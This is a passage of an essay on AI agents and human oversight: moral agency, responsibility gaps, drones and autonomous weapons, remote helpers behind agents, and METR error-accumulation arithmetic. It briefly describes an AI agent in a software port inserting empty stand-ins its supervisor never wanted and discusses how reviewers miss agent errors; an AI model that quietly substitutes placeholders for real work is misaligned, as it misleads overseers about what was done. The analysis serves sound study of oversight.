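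Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons has dated. A chatbot can now revise its answer when a user types an objection, and few chatbots would need a special rule about vaccines. She could reply that the chatbot responds to the words and not to the child's welfare, and she may be right. But then her argument no longer predicts anything that the machine will fail to do, and it depends entirely on the claim that acting for a reason requires caring about it. She cites psychopaths, who she thinks can't appreciate morality because they lack the necessary feelings, though they may be very intelligent and can discuss moral arguments. Courts still generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes.

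### Moral agents without feelings

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended "mind-less morality" in a 2004 paper. In their view, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without a prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. Such an agent is accountable for any harm it causes, but is responsible only if it also had the right kind of intentions. On this view, people can modify, disconnect or delete a harmful program without deciding whether it has a mind.

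Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent means that people may praise or blame it. Much of this dispute is about what "moral agent" means. Floridi and Sanders's definition helps an engineer decide which system to fix, but it doesn't show that the system should pass sentence on anyone.

Corporations are a harder case for Véliz. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be an agent in its own right, with aims and policies that no single member chose. They hold it responsible for an action if it faced a moral choice, could judge the options and controlled which one it took. These conditions don't require the company to feel anything, and an AI system might one day meet them.

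One reply, as Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, is that companies are full of people who have feelings. When a board votes to close a dangerous mine, its members can picture the accident. The corporate example may therefore show only that the feelings can belong to the members rather than the company.

Semler tries to show that a moral agent doesn't need to be conscious. She imagines a team of philosophers and engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent but have no way to make it conscious. The robot would have to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. She considers whether the team would fail at any of these. Acting requires beliefs and desires, but someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without feeling anything in particular. Possessing a concept such as equality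 means being able to apply it correctly and flexibly. Semler grants that other moral concepts are more closely connected with experience, and she doesn't claim that any existing AI system has all four abilities. But if her argument works, a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't by itself disqualify it from making moral decisions.

### When the machine decides better

Philosophical Disquisitions describes an imaginary soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misreads the scene, so he picks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral understanding does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, insisting on the soldier would mean 200 wrongful attacks instead of 50. His understanding of why those attacks were wrong would be little comfort to the victims' families.

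The roboticist Ronald Arkin asks only that a machine do better than the average soldier. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that this standard is easier to meet than it sounds. It cites a US Army medical study in which some troops in Iraq admitted war crimes or said they didn't know what counted as one. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also opposes a ban for now, but doesn't say that armies should use the weapons.

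To replace the imaginary figures with real ones, people must first decide what counts as a wrong target. For example, they must decide whether a 15-year-old carrying ammunition is a legitimate target, and whether a strike on a commander may also kill two passers-by. A machine can be given a score of 5% only by comparing its choices with people's answers to such questions. So even if the machine then makes every individual choice, people have already made some of the moral decisions.

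The person affected by a decision may also be owed more than a good outcome. A defendant sentenced by flawless software might accept that the sentence was accurate and still object that nobody had heard him. At a hearing, he can speak to someone who understands what ten years in prison would take from him and who has to justify the sentence to his face. European data protection law contains a weaker version of this idea. It lets organisations make some legally significant decisions entirely by machine, but the person affected can usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

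This claim to a human decision has limits. If a hospital has one kidney and two equally suitable patients, it might draw lots. The patient who loses cannot fairly object that no person picked between them, provided that someone chose a fair procedure and can defend it. Enemy soldiers get no hearing even when a person decides to attack them. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should be worse for a combatant to be killed by a machine than by a person. They ask whether the usual worries apply equally to long-distance weapons that people guide. A gunner who shells a position 20 kilometres away never sees the people in it. The argument that individuals are owed a human decision therefore seems stronger in a courtroom or a benefits office than on a battlefield, although most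 of the debate has been about weapons.

### A contract signed in the third week

People who suffer harm also want someone to answer for it. Suppose a company running care homes lets an AI agent buy supplies and services and sign contracts. The purchasing manager tells it to cut costs without lowering standards. In its third week, the agent moves the maintenance of the backup generators to a cheaper firm, which promises to come within 48 hours instead of four. The agent's records list no residents who need electricity to breathe, because one home began taking such patients only that month. Then the power fails, the generator doesn't start, and a resident dies.

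The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that traditional accounts of responsibility involve a person whose action has a direct and well-defined consequence. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can break this connection. We hold people responsible for a machine when they can predict and control what it does, but if it keeps learning while in use, its makers and users may be unable to do either. Society must then give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

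In 2007, Robert Sparrow considered who could be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon might attack the wrong people, and unfair to blame a commander who couldn't control its choice of target. He also thought it pointless to blame the weapon, because it could not be punished. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

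Everyone in the care-home case has a similar defence, because none of them foresaw the contract. The manager, who used the agent, had told it to maintain standards and never saw the contract. The company that deployed the agent gave it signing powers only after a successful trial. The developer had never heard of the home and had advised customers to review important contracts. By Sparrow's reasoning, there might be no one to hold responsible.

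But they could have foreseen that something like this would happen. An agent that signs contracts for weeks will eventually sign one on incomplete information. The company could have kept the agent from signing any contract that residents' lives depend on, or made sure it learned of new patients. If the company did neither, it was careless in a familiar way. Schieman argues similarly in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by machines.

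It may still be hard to say how much blame each party deserves. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this difficulty from a true responsibility gap, in which nobody can be held to account. The difficulty is older than AI. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but a manslaughter prosecution collapsed. List and Pettit use the case to argue for holding the company itself responsible.

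A true gap remains possible if everyone took reasonable care and the resident died anyway, but the law can still decide who pays. Employers are often liable for their employees' wrongs even if they supervised them properly. Under a British act of 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers, even though no employee had been watching the conversation. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

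Compensation may not satisfy the resident's family, who may want someone to blame. If everyone was careful, there may be nobody to blame, but someone still decided to use the agent, and the family can reasonably expect that person to explain the decision. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that military robots should be able to respond appropriately when people blame them. This might improve the robots but would do little for the family, and Véliz warns that blaming machines lets the people who designed and deployed them escape blame.

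### Blaming the nearest person

An operator appointed to close the responsibility gap may have little power to prevent the failures they are blamed for. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Elish argues that a nominal operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

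In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software kept misclassifying her. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road and could probably have stopped the car. But her job was to stay alert while the car drove itself, and she had no say in how the software worked or whether the emergency braking was disabled.

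The care-home company could likewise hire someone to approve all the agent's contracts. If 300 arrived every week, she would soon be signing them without reading them. The residents would be no safer, but the company could dismiss her after the next death. Blaming an approver is fair only if she had the time and information to judge the contract and the authority to reject it. Lawmakers can also prevent such scapegoating. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

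### Refusing an unlawful order

Another reason to keep people in a chain of command is that they can refuse orders. This applies even if a machine never makes a mistake, because a perfectly obedient weapon is especially dangerous when the order is criminal. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, but some of the men refused to shoot. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown out.

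A government that wants to fire on its own citizens normally needs many soldiers and police officers to cooperate, but with autonomous weapons it might need only a few technicians. Mass surveillance by AI would replace many officials who might object or leak. Anthropic has objected to both uses of its technology and is now in a legal dispute with the US military, as Gulf Today reports.

My Lai also shows how unreliable this protection is, because most of those who received the order to shoot did not stop the killing. Developers could build machines that refuse such orders, as chatbots already refuse some requests. But whoever controls a model's training can remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas a general has to win over 10,000 soldiers separately. A machine that disobeys on moral grounds is also harder to control, which is what Suleyman wants to avoid when he asks for subordinate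 AI. Someone has to decide whose unlawful orders it should resist, and what happens if it mistakes a lawful order for an unlawful one.

A single operator does little to protect people against unlawful orders. With one loyal officer supervising 1,000 armed drones, a government would be almost as free to give such orders as it would be with no officer at all. People are protected when an order requires the cooperation of many others who don't all answer to the same small group. If the reason for requiring a human is conscience, however, one conscientious person could be enough.

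### Which decisions and which person

If the moral argument succeeds, people must make certain decisions, such as whether to kill, imprison or withdraw treatment. Some person or organisation must then also answer for what the agent does between those decisions, but nobody has to approve each step.

How specific the human decision must be depends on the case. Whether it is right to kill a particular person depends on facts about that person and the circumstances at the time, so a general permission given three weeks earlier would not answer Purves and colleagues' objection. For the generator contract, a rule set in advance might have been enough, such as one that sent the manager any contract that could affect a resident's survival.

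Such a rule works only if something recognises the cases it covers. The agent treated the generator contract as a comparison of prices and call-out times. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally capable and good would have to make moral judgements of its own. Long-running agents give this some support, because moral questions come up during ordinary work and an agent has to notice them before it can pass them to anyone. People can keep every moral decision for themselves only if they examine every step, but they can reserve particular kinds of decision by name. In the care homes, a manager would read and sign every contract for generators, oxygen and medicines, and the company would be responsible for all the other contracts, including those nobody read.

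## The comparison with remotely piloted drones

Another argument for operators compares AI agents with drones, and doesn't depend on consciousness or morality. Armed forces call the Predator an unmanned aircraft, but people fly it, aim its cameras and fire its missiles. Companies now call their AI agents autonomous. The argument is that "unmanned" only meant the crew was sitting somewhere else, so "autonomous" probably means much the same, and AI agents must have people running them too.

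"Unmanned" and "autonomous" mean different things, however. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board, but a person may still decide where it flies. An autonomous system makes some decisions without a person, whether or not anyone is on board. The Predator drone is unmanned but mostly not autonomous, while an airliner landing on autopilot is briefly autonomous with 200 people inside. The comparison could still be right if companies have people working out of sight behind their AI agents, as air forces do with drones, and some companies do.

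### Who operates a Predator

A pilot on the ground flies the Predator or its larger successor, the Reaper, and releases its weapons. Beside the pilot, a sensor operator points the cameras and holds a laser on the target to guide the missile. An intelligence coordinator passes information between these two and the analysts and troops they support. The crew may be in Nevada and the aircraft over Afghanistan. Because the satellite link delays their commands, a second crew near the runway usually handles take-off and landing.

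Many more people work behind them. Mindell, in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, an extract from his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, says that one Predator patrol takes more than 150 people. A patrol is four aircraft that take turns watching one place continuously, so each aircraft needs about 38 people. In 2009, nearly 4% of all US Air Force personnel worked on the Predator. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* cites a figure of 19 analysts to study one patrol's recordings, and a forecast that new wide-area cameras would raise this to as many as 2,000.

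If its satellite link fails, a remotely piloted drone stops fighting and follows a route that its crew loaded beforehand, which typically takes it to a place where they can try to reconnect or bring it down. This doesn't always work. In September 2009 a crew lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down before it could leave the country's airspace.

### "Supervised by human operators at some level"

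People who make the comparison can cite good authorities, such as the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) states that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level" and that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

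The comparison with soldiers makes the claim about supervision "at some level" much weaker than it sounds. Soldiers have orders, rules and a commander who answers for them, but a patrol may spend a night out of radio contact and make its own decisions. Nobody would say that the commander was operating the patrol that night. If the commander was still supervising it "at some level", a machine can be supervised in the same sense when nobody is watching it or able to stop it.

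Some of the Board's examples fit this reading. Radio travels badly through seawater, so an underwater vehicle might carry out its whole mission alone and transfer its data after a ship recovers it. The Board thought limits on communication at sea practically forced designers to give these vehicles more autonomy. It also described a US Navy laboratory's ground station for small satellites as completely automated.

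The Board was arguing for more autonomy. It complained that the armed forces made too little use of functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing or returning to base when the link fails. It thought that some military leaders were holding back because the word "autonomy" made them imagine computers acting without control, and its sentence about supervision was meant to reassure them. The Board was also describing the equipment of its time, having finished gathering information in October 2011. It could reassure those leaders and describe that equipment without showing that a machine could never run without an operator.

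David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a qualified pilot, makes a more ambitious case in his book, which describes three myths about autonomy. The myth of linear progress is that machines advance from human control through remote control to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that a machine takes over a person's job and leaves the rest of the work unchanged. In practice, the machine usually changes the work and creates new jobs around it. The myth of full autonomy is that a robot can operate entirely on its own. People have still shaped its behaviour and remain involved somewhere.

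In MIT News' *Robots and us*, he says his argument is based on 40 years of examples rather than first principles. Engineers expected the Apollo spacecraft to fly to the moon automatically with the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling the landings with a computer's help. Airliners have excellent automation, but their pilots still constantly correct small mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers. Oceanographers expected fully automated submersibles to be the future, until better communications made it more useful to keep a person in touch with the vehicle.

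These are good reasons to doubt that removing people always counts as progress. But they mostly show that people improved the results, not that the machines couldn't have worked without them. The submersibles are hard to fit to a permanent rule, because people became more involved when the communications link improved. Where there is no link, as under thick sea ice, the vehicle has to operate on its own.

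In 2015 Mindell also predicted that fully driverless cars would be less successful than cars that helped a human driver, and he called Google's approach brittle. Google's project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driving seat. Mindell could fairly reply that Waymo still has people elsewhere in the network, but they don't drive the cars remotely the way a Predator pilot flies a drone.

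### Drones that finish their own attacks

The military side of the comparison has also changed, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Hitting one target with one small attack drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who monitors the sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. Most of these drones fall or drift away if jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the pilot.

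With terminal guidance, software takes over from the pilot for the last part of the flight. Once the pilot has flown the drone towards the target and locked on to it, the software tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the link to the pilot is lost. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, found that autonomous navigation made strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* quotes her underlying figures, a rise in the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%, with the software covering the final 100 to 1,000 metres.

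The multiple and the percentages don't quite match. A rise from 20% to 70% is a 3.5-fold improvement, but a rise from 10% to 80% is eightfold. Even the smaller gain matters a lot to the crews, who needed five to ten drones per hit on average at the old rates and need fewer than two at the new ones. Each successful strike therefore requires less of the pilot's time and control.

These drones were rare when Bondar wrote, making up about 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases by her estimate (Breaking Defense, 2025). Breaking Defense also reported that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would have meant about a million drones.

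A person still picks the target in all of this. Nover reported in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Bondar said in 2025 that "killer robots" were not on the battlefield in Ukraine, at least not yet. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls what exists "task-level autonomy", meaning software takes over particular jobs such as tracking.

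CSIS said in a 2026 paper that nobody had fielded a drone that was autonomous from start to finish, meaning one that could take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target and choose how to strike it. It thought Russia had come closest with its V2U drone. But later in the paper, CSIS urged the United States to start experimenting because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements can't both be true in the same sense of "autonomous". The first, more cautious statement is probably the better guide because it comes with a definition.

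### A reported test near Bakhmut

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that a drone had found and killed people without an operator. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of the article, attributes the claim to a single senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. If the claim is true, the military half of the comparison no longer holds for every drone.

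Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the drone maker Aero Center, described an autonomous drone attack at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. He said that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After about ten minutes they switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which AI software searched the area and attacked whatever it recognised as a target. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. The unit then flew piloted drones over the area to see the results, which Kokhanovskyy gave as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

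The evidence for the deaths is thin. Шподарева (2026) notes in *Без оператора і без зв’язку* that Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. There is no recording of the attack, and 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* adds that nobody has published other proof. The piloted drones saw what was on the ground afterwards, in a sector where artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people. The date is also uncertain, because Kokhanovskyy placed the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but the large one around Bakhmut took place in 2023, three years before he spoke. He also sells drones, and said that the government was discussing looser rules with companies like his.

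Later coverage adds no second witness. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reasonably treats the story as a manufacturer's claim. Главком calls it the first public admission of a combat use with confirmed deaths, but "confirmed" is too strong because the deaths were inferred from later flights. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish-made drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody established that it had killed anyone either.

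It is easier to believe that such a weapon is possible. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter and then dives on it. Nobody steers it or approves the attack. It is a much simpler machine than the one Kokhanovskyy described, because it doesn't have to tell a soldier from a farmer.

Kokhanovskyy said that the test was never extended because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment was not involved in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved and that Ukraine is careful to avoid civilian deaths. The British researcher Anthony King thinks that human control is also still more effective. Ukrainian drones may therefore have operators because the ministry requires them, because the drones work better that way, or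 both. The first reason would disappear if the ministry changed its rule, even if the drones stayed the same.

### What American policy requires

The United States does not forbid weapons without a human operator, although people often assume it does. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, whether or not a person is supervising it.

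The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate, and a commander might exercise it when deciding where and when to launch. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further instructions. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. When the Pentagon issued the current text, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

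This text may change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest revision to January 2023, but in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a separate change to the rules for choosing targets. In April the Pentagon approved a version that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is compatible with the document because the official was describing present practice.

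Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. It was still a concept in mid-October, with a target date of October 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

The most public argument about this has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that his company would not supply Claude for them. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might later prove important for defence. The Pentagon said it didn't want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

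The government then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the June memorandum also stops AI companies from withdrawing a model the military already uses, even over safety concerns. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

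Amodei objects that current systems make too many mistakes. This objection would weaken as the systems improved, unlike the moral case against letting a machine kill at all, which he was not making. The Pentagon says that it will keep people involved and that a supplier should not be the one to enforce this. Neither side claims that a weapon inherently needs an operator, and the dispute is largely about who decides when a machine is reliable enough.

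### Helpers for cars and phone calls

Civilian companies also use people to support machines that appear to work alone. Waymo's cars can send requests for help to remote staff, for example at a confusing road closure. Waymo says the staff look at the car's camera images and answer a question or suggest a path. The car's software can accept or reject the advice, and it controls the steering and braking throughout. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

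Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The company has an interest in this result, though it published its method. The cars could also ask for help, so the figure doesn't measure how safely they would drive if nobody answered.

Google's Duplex, which telephoned restaurants to book tables, relied on people more heavily. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that in 2019 about a quarter of Duplex's calls began with a human caller, and 15% of the calls that the AI began needed a person to intervene. Someone in a call centre therefore took part in about 36% of the calls (25% plus 15% of the remaining 75%).

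Meta is now testing something similar with its personal agent, Muse, which can phone businesses to make appointments or ask for quotes. Muse can also have a human contractor make the call. Meta turned this feature on for half of its employees, and according to internal posts seen by Reuters, the human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time, more often than the AI alone. Some employees worried that contractors might hear personal information.

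One insurance company repeatedly hung up when it realised that an AI was calling. Muse might have handled the conversation well, but the company's staff wouldn't talk to a machine, so a person was necessary. A more capable agent would have the same trouble unless it pretended to be human. If the insurer started to accept automated calls, the contractor would no longer be needed.

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a shopping agent in 2024 that had human helpers. When TechCrunch asked it to buy toothpaste, one attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and another succeeded after eight hours. Perplexity said that people gave "occasional support" but wouldn't say how often, so customers couldn't tell how much of the shopping the agent did. OpenAI was more open about human involvement in its browsing agent, Operator. When the agent got stuck, it could hand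 control back to the user, who then knew that a person was doing the work.

### How far the comparison goes

The people who operate or supervise these machines differ in how many of the steps they choose. A Predator's crew chooses nearly every step of its mission, from where it flies to what it watches. A Ukrainian pilot with terminal guidance chooses the target and leaves the final approach to the software. Waymo's assistants may suggest a path, but the car makes thousands of small driving decisions without them. In the Bun port, Sumner chose the stages and Claude chose most of the steps, including the use of empty stand-ins that Sumner never wanted. In this respect, agents with long-horizon goals are the least like the Predator, because people use them to avoid choosing the steps themselves.

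A Predator crew also sees what is happening early enough to intervene. The video reaches them after a short delay, but the aircraft can circle for hours, so they can usually wait, ask a lawyer or call off the attack. A remote assistant couldn't brake for a child who ran into the road, because the crash would be over before the assistant understood the picture, so Waymo leaves braking to the car. Software agents can act even faster. At its busiest, the Bun project produced a commit about every five seconds. Perplexity's agent spent eight hours on the toothpaste, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. A person with access to a log is much further from the work than a pilot with a live picture, and may also trust the machine too much to read the log.

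Losing contact has almost opposite effects on a Predator and an AI agent. For the Predator's crew it is an emergency, and the aircraft gives up its mission and heads for a safe place because it can't do the job without them. An agent running on a company's servers doesn't need a connection to its user, and long-running agents normally work without one. If the user goes to bed, the agent carries on, and it may be partway through an expensive task by morning. Developers can make an agent stop when nobody answers within a set time, but they have to decide to do this, and it defeats part of the purpose of leaving the agent alone.

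Staffing differs even more. The Predator takes about 38 people per aircraft, and a small Ukrainian drone takes three to six. Waymo has one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars or so, and Sumner supervised 64 copies of Claude by himself. These counts aren't strictly comparable. Mindell's Predator figure includes everyone needed to keep a patrol going around the clock, while Waymo's leaves out its mechanics, cleaners and engineers, and Sumner's leaves out the people who built Claude. But the gap is far too large for differences in counting to explain all of it.

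One person can cover many machines only if they don't all need help at the same time. Suppose each car needs help once every two hours and each request takes a minute to answer. An assistant with 43 cars would be busy for about 22 minutes of each hour. If something causes all 43 cars to need help at once, the last one waits 43 minutes for its answer.

Waymo had this problem in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that cars blocked junctions while they waited. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Most of those cars evidently did not need a human answer, and the stopped cars blocked traffic partly because their designers had made them wait for one.

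### From "often" to "always"

The comparison gives people good reason to be suspicious of the word "autonomous". The Air Force never concealed the Predator's crews, but the public talked about the aircraft as if it flew itself. Perplexity's customers couldn't have discovered how much its checkers did. Anyone told that an agent completed a task alone needs to know who else was working on it, how often they stepped in and what they could change. Without that information, they can't tell how much of the agent's success rate is due to human help.

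An argument that operators will always be needed has to explain what keeps them in place, and the reason differs in each case. The Predator has a crew because its designers moved the cockpit to the ground and left most of the decisions there. Ukraine keeps a person in the final stage at least partly because its government insists. Muse's contractors sometimes make calls because businesses hang up on machines, and Waymo's assistants deal with junctions its cars have trouble with. New designs, laws, habits or better software could remove these reasons one at a time, and the Predator's example makes that neither impossible nor likely. Mindell's examples, which span 40 years, are a reason to doubt that the last few difficult cases will disappear soon.

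The people who built, maintain and own a machine may all be absent while it runs, like Halpern's long-gone programmer. A defender of the comparison can still count them as operators, but doing so gives nobody a reason to watch an AI agent at work.

If people took part in 36% of Duplex's calls, the AI handled the other 64% without human help, whether or not it got the booking. Google still had to keep people available, because neither it nor Duplex could tell which calls would go wrong until they had started. Duplex could detect many of its own difficulties and signal for help, and a restaurant booking takes only a few minutes. An agent that works for days has far more opportunities to go wrong, and might not detect when it does.

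## How errors accumulate over long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. With 500 steps, the figure falls below 1%. This accumulation of errors is the main practical argument for keeping an operator on long tasks. The strength of the argument depends on how often agents make such mistakes and how many of them people or software catch in time.

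### A half-life for agents

Much of the evidence on how often agents fail comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and gives AI agents the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which this curve crosses 50%.

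METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. The hours in the calculations below are hours of human work.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation of METR's early results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, however much of it is already done. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines with task length in the way a radioactive material decays:

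S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and h is the 50% time horizon, which works as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

By the spring of 2026, the best models had reached a horizon of roughly 16 hours on METR's tests. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 5.2-hour task and about an 18% chance on a 40-hour task, a normal working week. An employer who can accept only one failure in 100 would have to limit this agent to tasks of about 14 minutes, and one who can accept only one in 1,000 would have to limit it to about 83 seconds.

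Ord claimed that, on METR's tasks, the hazard (an agent's chance of failing at each moment, if it hasn't failed already) was roughly constant. He thought this pattern suggested that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, that failing any of these means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Ten blocks of four hours

An operator can greatly improve these odds by reviewing the work in stages. Suppose someone divides the 40-hour task into ten four-hour blocks, reviews each block when the agent finishes it, and has the agent redo any that are wrong. The agent gets a four-hour block right 84% of the time (2^(−4/16)), so it needs 1.19 attempts per block on average, or about 48 hours of work for the whole task. If the reviews are perfect, the task always succeeds eventually. If the operator reviewed only the finished product and had the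 agent start again whenever it was wrong, the agent would need 5.7 attempts on average, or about 226 hours.

Reviewers miss some errors, however. Suppose the reviewer catches only 80% of the failed blocks. Each attempt then has an 84.1% chance of being right, a 12.7% chance of being wrong and sent back to the agent, and a 3.2% chance of being wrong but accepted. Of the blocks the reviewer accepts, 96.4% are right (84.1 ÷ 87.3), so the chance that all ten are right is about 69%.

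Checking the work more often barely improves the chance of success. With forty one-hour blocks, the same reviewer raises it to 70%, and even constant checking couldn't raise it past 71%, because the reviewer still misses one fatal error in five. With the original ten blocks, catching 95% of the failed blocks instead of 80% raises it to 91%. These catch rates are invented, and real reviewers may well do worse.

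The calculation also assumes that the agent's work can be undone. Draft code is easy to throw away, but if the agent emailed 4,000 customers in the second block, redoing the block would not undo those emails and would send the customers another one. The calculation further assumes that an error is visible at the review, but the file-name placeholder in the Bun port was not visible then.

The third assumption, that failures are independent, is probably the least realistic. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Sending back a block that the agent fails every time is a waste of time. Suppose that half of the failures in the 40-hour task come from blocks the agent can't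 do. Then the agent is capable of doing all ten blocks in only 44% of cases. In the rest, even a perfect reviewer can't fix the problem by asking for another attempt, so someone must rewrite the instructions or do that part of the work.

### Whether the risk falls as the work goes on

METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, don't fit a constant hazard well. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. A constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours.

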